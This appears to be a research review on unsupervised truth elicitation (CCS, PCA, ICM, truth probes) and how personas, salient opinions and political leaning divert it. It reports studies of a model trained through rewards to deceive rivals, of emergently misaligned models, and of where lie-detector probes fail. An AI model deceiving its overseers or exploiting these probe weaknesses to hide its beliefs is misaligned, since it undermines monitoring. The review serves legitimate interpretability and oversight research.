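With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified film reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations. When every text ended in "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. However, when Chinchilla had to choose the topic of an encyclopaedia entry, PCA and k-means still identified the topic well, because the correct answer lay along the first principal component and the added word along the second.

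The next experiment used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than stray words like "banana". The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then included a review, Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative (chosen at random), and the question "What do you think?" The two texts in each contrast pair ended with the answers "positive" and "negative". All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the tone of the review poorly. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups, and the problem appeared at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers examined.

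One mention of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, the researchers had to repeat the opinion, and they used five mentions in their main comparison. They suspect instruction training made this model more robust.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not track Alice's opinion. Each text contains "positive" or "negative" twice, once as her opinion and once as the answer. A feature for whether the two words match would be high for one text in each pair and low for the other. A probe that read this feature would predict Alice's opinion every time without representing Alice.

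The prompt allows two further explanations. Everyone copies Alice, so her answer is also the most likely next word, and a feature that tracks how expected the last word is would give the same result. Alice is also an expert, so when the model is uncertain about a review, her opinion is some evidence of the right answer. The search might then have found the model's estimate of the truth after her opinion had changed it.

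### The Alice who will not say "Company"

A third experiment removed the matching words. The prompt showed Alice choosing between two topics for each of three short texts. She labelled an album correctly but labelled an audio company as an animal, and the prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company". The prompt then gave a new text and two topics, and the contrast pair completed "Alice says" with each choice. Half of the new texts were about companies. The prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the new text, so the model had to work out her answer.

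With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies but did well on other topics. The rest gave the correct answers on every topic. PCA and k-means also mostly gave correct answers on companies, although plots of the activations showed separate clusters for Alice's answers as well as for the correct ones.

| Model | Random words | Alice's stated opinion | Anti-capitalist Alice |
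|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-70B | searches followed the word on film reviews, less so on topics | searches followed Alice after one mention | almost half of CCS probes followed Alice; PCA and k-means did not |
| T5-11B | similar on film reviews, with lower accuracy | searches followed Alice after one mention | probes mostly separated companies from other topics, with or without her politics |
| T5-FLAN-XXL | more resistant, but CCS probes split | searches mostly followed Alice after five mentions | searches gave correct answers |

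The third experiment is the closest of the three to the Darwin case, but its result appeared in only one model and with one method. The share of probes, almost half, also doesn't show which kind of probe a CCS user would get. Under the original procedure, that depends on whether Alice's probes or the correct ones reach the lower loss.

Calling the result Alice's belief is also a problem. Darwin was sincere about the aether, but the prompt states that Alice gives the wrong answer on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. She presumably knows that a drinks company is a company, so a probe that reproduces her answers tracks what she would say, which in this prompt differs from what she thinks.

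In a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say they also tried to show CCS recovering a set of sincerely held mistaken beliefs. They made a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with such beliefs. If CCS followed the stance, its probes should have made the corresponding mistakes. Instead, the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another.

The researchers list five possible reasons for the failure. The hypothesis might be wrong, Chinchilla might have been too weak to notice the pattern, or the code might have had a bug. The search might also have found no robust direction, or the probes might have behaved differently on the statements used to interpret them than on those used to train them. The researchers are sure that this last problem occurred. Most still put the probability that the hypothesis is correct at about 90 to 95 per cent,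 and one put it at 75, but they were less confident than before the experiment. Because the failure has so many possible causes, it is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, but the 2023 work still contains no clear case of a search recovering a character's sincere and mistaken outlook.

The last prompt in the series describes a Professor Smith, who must take every question literally and avoid common myths. It was tested with Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The searches did poorly with an ordinary prompt, and the professor prompt improved their accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Accuracy also improved when the prompt kept these instructions but left out the professor, so the improvement isn't evidence that the searches followed a persona. The experiment shows that a small change of prompt can alter what a search returns, which is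 a problem for anyone who has no labels for choosing a prompt.

### Political leaning against factual correctness

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the main recent test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They wanted data closer to what a search might be run on in practice, where a feature other than truth stands out without anyone having added it deliberately. They also studied unbalanced training sets and questions without a definite answer.

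These tests used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the results do not show how a default character would affect a search.

The experiments used three datasets. The first was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each paired with one correct and one incorrect solution. The experiments added a distraction unrelated to which solution was correct: a professor's answer that agreed with one of the two, extra punctuation in one solution, or a change of tense. The second was LIAR, which contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. These two labels are uncorrelated, so a search cannot get one right by following the other. The third was Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites labelled for toxicity, sexual explicitness and similar qualities.

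The methods included CCS and PCA, as well as some that don't use activations. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, those labeled examples go into the next prompt, and the model labels the data again, over several rounds. Easy-to-hard training uses labels only from an easy task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to the harder data.

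| Data | What the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | correct solution | professor's answer | most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| GSM8K | correct solution | punctuation | most stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | correct solution | tense | most stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | political leaning | factual correctness | all methods agreed more with leaning |
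| LIAR | factual correctness | political leaning | all except ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with leaning |
| Civil Comments | sexual explicitness | toxicity | all except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as closely or more so |

The LIAR results are the most relevant to personas. A left-wing character would accept most left-wing statements and reject most right-wing ones, so a search that sorts statements by political leaning classifies them roughly as a partisan would. The researchers did not include a partisan character in the prompt, and they explicitly asked whether each statement was factually correct. Like Burns and colleagues, they used the labels to choose which side of each unsupervised probe counted as true.

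However, the model might have only combined the statement's political leaning with the answer "True" or "False", much as it combined "Banana" with the answer in the earlier experiment, without representing a partisan's opinions. Testing statements on which a party's supporters disagree with its usual positions could help separate the two explanations.

Llama 3.1 8B may also lack the facts needed to classify many of the PolitiFact claims as true or false. A small model can probably recognise a left-wing statement from its subject and vocabulary, but checking a claim about a state budget takes specific knowledge. In the toy case's terms, this might make the separation along the truth direction small. A larger model might do better, although oversight is most needed on questions where even a large model's knowledge is incomplete.

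The professor experiment is better designed than the Alice experiment in one respect. The prompt gives the professor's view as a number, and the model has to judge the claim that the first solution is more correct than the second. A feature that detects whether two words match would not be enough, because the model has to connect the number to one of the solutions and then to "True" or "False".

However, a fall of more than 10 points doesn't show that a search always followed the professor, which would give a score of 50 per cent because the professor agrees with the correct solution half the time. A model might also reasonably rely on a professor for a problem it cannot solve, since nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is right only half the time.

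Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer causes the largest fall in accuracy because it is the most salient of the three distractions. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the same falls that salience is meant to explain.

### Do many probes or a few easy labels help?

Even if the most salient feature in a dataset is a stance, truth might be the second or tenth most salient. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of many probes, using either the first 128 or 256 principal components or the same number of random directions, and tried two ways of weighting the scores.

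One way uses no labels. It adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current total on more than half of the examples, so that probes with opposite signs do not cancel out. The other way uses the number comparisons. It measures how well each probe ranks true comparisons above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and gives better probes exponentially more weight:

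$$w_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{AUROC}_i - 0.5}{0.1}\right)$$

This ranking score is usually called AUROC. A probe that scores 0.9 gets a weight of $e^{4}$, about 55 times that of a probe at chance. A component that tracks political leaning should get little weight, because number comparisons don't involve politics.

The researchers also trained a single probe on both kinds of data, adding the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled examples to a supervised loss on the easy ones. The unlabelled data should help the probe fit the hard task, and the labels should make it less likely to pick up features unrelated to truth.

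Only the ensembles of PCA components avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they followed toxicity on Civil Comments. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues summarize the gains from ensembles as occasional and unreliable. Even on LIAR, agreeing more with the facts than with political leaning is a weak test, since a method could pass it while performing only slightly better than chance.

The failure of easy-to-hard training on LIAR is perhaps more surprising. The probe was trained on correct labels from a task with no political content, yet its classifications of political statements still matched political leaning more closely than fact. Training on a few reliable labels therefore does not guarantee that a probe will track truth on other subjects.

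In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues proposed another possible remedy, which groups similar contrast pairs and centres the activations of each group separately. If one group contained only problems where the professor backed the first solution, his opinion would be constant within the group, and centring would remove it. When Canavan and colleagues tried the method on the professor data, it did not appreciably improve the accuracy of CCS or PCA. A likely reason is that grouping activations by similarity does not reliably group them by the professor's opinion, though the published comparison doesn't test this.

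### Searching for labels instead of directions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels, whereas CCS searches for a direction in activation space. ICM uses a pretrained model to measure how predictable each label is from all the others, and scores sets higher when their labels are easy to predict and do not contradict one another.

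Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. The score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum is the mutual predictability. To compute each term, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and read off the probability the model gives to the remaining label. $I(D)$ counts contradictions under a simple rule, for example that two different answers to a problem cannot both be correct. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between mutual predictability and $I(D)$.

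Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM improves one set step by step. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and fixes any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and declines. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the first step and about a 1 per cent chance by step 2,560. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search move away from poor initial labels.

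Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels ICM had found. They compared the results with those of CCS, reported at its best layer, and with those of training on benchmark or human labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
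| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For the first two tasks, the supplied labels were the benchmarks' correct answers. For Alpaca, they were single judgements by human annotators, and ICM did better than training on those. Wen and colleagues also used ICM at a larger scale, to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

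The search's results appear to depend mostly on predictability. Removing the contradiction rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. But the rule was essential on Alpaca, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels very predictable but useless.

ICM failed on a preference the model had no way to guess. The researchers decided they liked poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which only one used the word "sun". They asked the model which poem was better without mentioning their taste. ICM's labels agreed with theirs no more often than chance.

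This result is also relevant to characters. A reader who always prefers the poem that mentions the sun is perfectly consistent and follows a rule that is easy to state, but the search did not return that reader's preferences. Logical consistency alone is evidently not enough to make ICM return a stance. The stance must also be a likely answer to the question according to the model's predictions.

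### Could a character's labels score as well as true ones?

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features satisfy a consistency test. It does remove one ambiguity of CCS, whose loss stays the same when every verdict is reversed. With mutual predictability, reversing the labels makes them harder for a pretrained model to predict, because words in the prompt such as "True" keep their ordinary meaning.

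Whether it also rules out a well-known character is less clear. The following example is an inference from the formula, and its probabilities are invented. Suppose ICM has to label 100 statements about physics, 80 of which Darwin would judge correctly. The true labels and Darwin's labels both avoid contradictions, so only predictability matters. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 in either set for the 80 statements Darwin gets right, the result depends on the other 20.

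| Labels | Probability of each of the 20 disputed labels | Sum of log-probabilities over all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the model knows the subject well | 0.95 | −5.1 |
| True, and the model is unsure of the subject | 0.7 | −11.2 |
| Darwin's, and the model recognises a Victorian's views | 0.9 | −6.2 |
| Darwin's, and the model does not recognise them | 0.2 | −36.3 |

A score closer to zero is better. Darwin's labels score worse than the true labels if the model predicts the correct physics answers well, and much worse if the other labels don't reveal whose views they are. They score better than the true labels if the model can predict a Victorian naturalist's answers more confidently than the correct ones. For a hard question, predicting what a textbook, a political party or a cautious expert would say may well be easier than working out the answer. The search would then favour that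 source's labels on the questions for which people have no labels of their own.

Some of Wen and colleagues' results count against this worry. TruthfulQA has an obvious rival to the truth, the views of a person who believes common myths, but ICM with Llama 3.1 70B still reached 90.9 per cent accuracy. In another test, with the 8B model, the researchers started the search with entirely wrong labels, roughly as such a person would. Accuracy dropped only moderately because later steps corrected the early labels. However, TruthfulQA is a public benchmark, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama had seen it in training.

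In a second case, five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Their labels fully satisfied ICM's consistency rule but were only 60 per cent accurate on the test set. ICM reached about 80 per cent, almost the same as training on the correct labels. It did not settle on what people would guess, though the model may never have been able to predict those guesses well.

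The contrary evidence comes from bootstrapped prompting, a method related to ICM that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. On LIAR, its labels followed political leaning when the prompt asked about facts. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, and bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal opinions as correct. A method based on predicting labels from other labels thus arrived at a coherent stance that nobody had asked for. Because these opinions have no correct answer, only the LIAR result involves direct competition between a stance and the truth, and the small model used on LIAR may not have known the facts.

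A later paper, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), uses this tendency deliberately. It applies ICM to infer a persona's positions, on the grounds that someone's view on one issue constrains their likely views on related ones. The search runs from several random starts with Llama 3.1 70B and keeps the highest-scoring labels. The approach depends on the persona's values being coherent enough to score well. The Darwin example rests on the same premise, but questions of value do not test the persona's labels against true ones. A direct test would use factual statements that a well-known character reliably gets wrong, compute $U$ for the character's labels and for the true labels, and check which set the search returns.

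### Searches that aim for a stance

Some researchers deliberately use CCS to look for something other than factual truth. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model's activations separate harmful claims from safe ones. They paired statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" and "No" to each. In persona terms, the target is the stance of a decent person or a well-behaved assistant.

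They trained CCS probes on every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. Some pairs differed in wording, as in the example, while others differed only by the word "not". In the second dataset, "not" occurred in 52.8 per cent of the harmful statements and 47.5 per cent of the safe ones, so detecting the word could help a probe only slightly.

One of their measures, the contradiction index, estimates how often a probe gives both statements in a pair the same verdict:

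$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No})$$

If a probe gives the safe statement 0.92 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No", and the harmful one 0.14 and 0.86, the index is (0.92 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.86), or about 0.20. A probe that accepted both statements would score much higher. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of accepting one statement with the probability of rejecting the other, and is close to zero when the two probabilities match.

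In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probes separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75 per cent accuracy in 28 per cent of layers, compared with 1.6 per cent of layers in smaller models. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewording the pairs. The probes were therefore responding to the meaning of the negation, not only its position in the sentence.

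The separation was still modest, with a median contradiction index of 0.41 among the larger models' layers that reached 75 per cent accuracy. A probe that output 0.5 for every input would score 0.5 on this index and a perfect zero on polar consistency, so neither measure means much without the accuracy figure.

Sadiekh and colleagues interpret the probes' outputs as the model's beliefs, but many of the harmful statements in their dataset are also false. A probe that labels "Women are too emotional to lead" as false could be tracking the facts, what a considerate speaker would say, or what the model's developers trained it to say. Distinguishing these would require a dataset that included harmless falsehoods and unpleasant truths. They also describe one pattern as belief in the safe statements and the reverse pattern as belief in the harmful ones. Without labels, CCS cannot show which of these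 beliefs a model holds.

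## Does taking on a persona change what the model represents as true?

A persona can also make a search fail without adding a feature that competes with truth. If speaking as Darwin moved "The aether exists" to the true side of the model's own truth direction, a search could find that direction and still return Darwin's view.

Let $h$ be the activation for a statement and $w$ the truth direction in the ordinary model, and let $h'$ and $w'$ be their counterparts once the persona is in place. The truth reading then changes by

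$$w' \cdot h' - w \cdot h = w \cdot (h' - h) + (w' - w) \cdot h'$$

The term $w \cdot (h' - h)$ is how far the statement moves along the original direction, and $(w' - w) \cdot h'$ is the effect of the direction turning. Researchers who keep their original probe measure only the first term, while those who retrain it on the changed model measure the sum of both. This choice can change the result a lot.

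### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues looked for such changes in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and filled in each question with both answers. They recorded the activation at the answer token and trained a logistic-regression probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise how well it did, they used a margin:

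$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the non-factual answer scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, because the non-factual answer now scores higher.

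The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two questions with absurd answers, such as that the Earth is far larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions became negative. It also became negative for an ethics direction, and for both directions in Qwen3 14B.

This does not show that the model had come to represent false answers as true. In an ordinary chat, the factual answer is also the one the assistant is supposed to give, and the probe may have learnt to detect that instead. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this problem perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe trained to detect one is identical to a probe trained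 to detect the other. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's two AUROC scores must sum to one:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learnt through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth at the final layer, meaning it got the truth almost entirely backwards. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them perfectly. But because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may only be detecting a retained copy of it, which is easier than detecting a fact the model has to recall.

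Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They retrained their probe on data that included opposite-day versions of the science questions, labelled by the real facts, so it had to separate true from false whether or not the model was answering in reverse.

### Chakras and consciousness

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, taken from earlier research, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The retrained probe still ranked the factual answers higher on general science questions, but its margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

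| Questions | Correct answers, no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about the right answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?"

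The role the model is playing seems to matter more than the subject of the text. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the reading moved back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. When they extended the chakra conversation so that the model criticised its earlier answers, the reading moved part of the way back. Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings on that subject hardly changed. The change was slightly larger with a story in which a language model called Gemma becomes conscious.

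The researchers conclude that the model is playing a role and has not changed what it knows. The probe would label the chakra claims as factual in either case, so this conclusion is little help to someone monitoring the model.

The flip appeared in the first layers where the probe could detect factuality, a little over a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4B version. Larger models may adapt more to their role, or the smallest may be worse at following a long conversation.

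The conversations also affected CCS. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90 per cent of held-out general questions correctly without a preceding conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on general questions, where the labelled probe still worked. On questions about the conversation's topic, they were usually above chance before the conversation and near or below chance after it.

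### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues studied 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They used statements that varied in whether they are true today and whether the persona would have endorsed them. Darwin, for example, would have believed the false claim that the aether exists but rejected the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Among true claims, he accepted natural selection but would have rejected continental drift. The main comparison holds truth fixed by comparing false statements the persona would have endorsed with false statements the persona would have rejected.

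The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- Open Character Training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

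For comparison, they also tested emergently misaligned models, most of which had been through fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

They trained a truth probe on 1,600 plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and scaled its readings so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. To test how firmly each model held to a false claim, they wrote the claim into the model's side of a conversation and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A language model then judged whether the tested model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

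| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth reading | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. The 0.12 is a rise relative to falsehoods the character would reject, while the other two are direct rises. In the emergent misalignment row, the truth reading is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the percentages cover 13 categories of claim.

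The fine-tuned model played its characters convincingly, giving suitable answers to 98.4 per cent of questions about its identity, yet its truth readings barely changed. In an exchange from Sturgeon and colleagues' post about the work, the model, playing Darwin, asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it stays in character but withdraws the claim, replying that it is no physicist and should not have sounded so certain. The little commitment it shows is selective. Fine-tuned models maintained 64.9 per cent of the truths and 14.2 per cent of the falsehoods that their characters accepted, but only 0.5 per cent of the falsehoods that their characters would have rejected.

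Prompts had a small effect too. In Qwen, a system prompt raised the readings for falsehoods the character would believe by only 0.033 relative to other falsehoods. In Llama, prompting lowered the readings for both kinds of falsehood, but less for those the character would believe.

Some of this effect has little to do with the particular character. At layer 30 of Llama, biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 between the two kinds of falsehood, in the probe's unscaled units. The gap was 0.67 with facts about other characters and 0.33 with encyclopaedia facts. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. The layer 30 figures may also be unreliable, because the probe was trained on plain text. When Sturgeon and colleagues put known true and false statements into the chat format, the probe separated them no better than chance at layer 30, but its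 AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56.

### What emergent misalignment changes

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area also changed its truth readings for statements on subjects far from the training data. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, readings rose by 0.29 for statements denying historical atrocities, 0.27 for statements praising those responsible, and 0.16 for conspiracy theories, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The two largest rises were each only a little more than a quarter of the distance between the average false statement and the average true one.

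Several of the 13 categories concern morals, and in these a statement counts as false if it approves of theft or betrayal. A higher reading for such a statement might reflect a change of values. Holocaust denial is a clearer case because it contradicts a historical fact.

To check whether the amount of training explained the difference, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace using the same settings and number of examples as a misaligned model. The Lovelace model stood by its false claims 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for the misaligned model, and its truth reading rose less.

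However, standing by a claim is an imperfect test of belief. The misaligned models stood by false statements in every category, including ordinary factual errors whose readings had hardly changed, so part of the effect is a general tendency to stand by any claim. That tendency doesn't explain the whole effect, since the Llama model stood by 56 per cent of its false claims and only 35 per cent of its true ones.

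The truth direction also rotated. In Llama, the directions before and after misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.58, which Sturgeon and colleagues contrast with 0.97 for fine-tuning in character. But they measured the 0.58 at layer 56 and the 0.97 at layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity is 0.82 for fine-tuning in character and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so character training can rotate the truth direction more than emergent misalignment does.

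Rotation does not explain the higher readings in the misaligned model. With the original probe and scale, the reading for atrocity denial rose by 0.48, more than the 0.29 rise with a retrained probe.

The result for Open Character Training depends much more on the scoring method. At layer 56, the gap between the two kinds of falsehood widened by 0.04 when scored with the original probe, by 0.20 with a retrained probe, and by 0.39 with the original direction and a scale reset using the trained model's own true and false statements.

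Open Character Training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The truth reading for facts the character would have rejected also fell, but only when measured with the retrained probe. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning produced no comparable fall.

### Endorsement has its own direction

If the truth direction hardly moves during light role-play, the model must still have some way of determining what Darwin would say. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods a persona would endorse from falsehoods it would reject. The probe was 95.2 per cent accurate. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 to the truth direction, so the two are nearly perpendicular, as random directions would be.

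A direction that competes with truth can therefore exist even when the persona leaves the truth direction unchanged, as the toy case for CCS assumed. Whether a search would find that direction depends on how widely endorsement separates paired answers, which the 95.2 per cent accuracy does not measure.

The probe may also be detecting whether a statement resembles an outdated theory, rather than whether Darwin would believe it. Sturgeon and colleagues generated the falsehoods he would believe by asking for superseded theories and old misconceptions, and the ones he would reject by asking for invented historical events and errors about subjects he knew well. A feature that tracks Darwin's opinions should also separate natural selection from continental drift, although both are true. The existing statements would be enough to test this.

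Even nearly perpendicular directions can affect each other's readings. If two groups of statements differ by 10 units along one direction, that difference adds 0.5 units along another direction whose cosine similarity to the first is 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues removed the endorsement direction from the activations of the models that had been through Open Character Training. This shrank the gap between the two kinds of falsehood by 39 per cent in Llama and 22 per cent in Qwen, so most, but not all, of the shift in truth readings was separate from endorsement.

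### Alice, Bob and the middle layers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) asked whether the truth can still be read from a model's activations when it answers as a character who gets it wrong. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, Bob adds one to the first digit of the answer, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

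The researchers set out three hypotheses before the experiments. The first was that a character's knowledge might be readable only when that character is in the prompt. The second was that it might be readable in every context. The third was that the model might always represent the truth, or the views of some typical character, and adjust its output to suit whoever is speaking. Under the first hypothesis, no probe could recover the truth while the model was speaking as Bob.

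They trained probes on Alice's answers and tested them on prompts with Bob. They reported how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

$A$ is the probe's AUROC. The floor is the score of a probe that has learnt Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe that has learnt the true answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 75 per cent when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones. These results come from the earliest layers at which a probe nearly reached its best accuracy, usually around the middle of the model. In later layers, probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the true ones.

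The addition problems are a rather easy case, because the model has to work out the correct sum before it can apply Bob's rule. In another task, the model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and Bob only checks for words such as "not" and "never". A model could follow his rule there without working out the truth, but the best method still recovered 98 per cent of the gap.

Mallen and colleagues also trained probes for Bob's answers on prompts with Bob and tested them on prompts with Alice. The probes carried over and did not simply switch to the model's correct answers. This suggests that the model can represent a character's answers even when that character isn't speaking. However, Bob's rules are simple, so some of these probes may have detected words in the question rather than his answers.

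CCS recovered 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. When trained on all the questions, with both characters and both levels of difficulty, it recovered 15 per cent. PCA on the paired differences fell from 54 to 36 per cent. One likely reason is that Bob's verdicts were a competing feature in the mixed data, although that data also contained harder questions. Either way, both methods did worse when trained on the unlabelled questions they were designed for.

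### Do the findings conflict?

A conversation about chakras can reverse the truth reading, while a prompt to speak as Darwin hardly changes it. The difference doesn't seem to arise because Lampinen and colleagues read the activations too late, as Mallen and colleagues' results for late layers might suggest. The reversals in Gemma began a little over a third of the way through the model, whereas the readings under the Darwin prompt barely moved even at layer 56 of Llama's 80.

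The two studies also differ in where the claims appear. Lampinen and colleagues took their readings from answers in the model's turn, while Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's turn. This could matter because a model can speak as Darwin without treating what the user writes as Darwin's opinion. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the Darwin experiments because the model might never have made those statements itself. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving the statements to the model's turn made no significant difference.

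What the model has already said probably matters more. By the time Gemma answers questions about chakras, the conversation contains several turns of claims about them. The Darwin prompt specifies his name, period, manner of speaking and the limits of his knowledge, but does not mention the aether. In this respect the Darwin statements resemble Lampinen and colleagues' general science questions, whose readings also held steady. A persona might therefore change the readings for claims it has made in the conversation, but not for the other things it would believe. Researchers could test this by having a model argue for the aether as Darwin over several turns before taking the reading.

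Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing truth, lie and deception probes on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models played 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a wizard and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. Many of the probes failed, especially when the researchers placed the default assistant's true answers and the character's false ones under the same character prompt. This prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising the prompt.

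Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe separated the true and false answers best. It was trained on elementary facts, including examples in which an answer conflicts with an instruction. The truth could therefore still be read during role-play in the same Gemma model whose readings flipped in the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues' probe may have missed a direction that did not flip. Jayabahu notes that adding deceptive examples rules out one wrong interpretation of a probe but does not guarantee that only one direction remains. However, von Klinski and colleagues' dataset uses single questions, so it does not show whether their probe would still work in a long conversation.

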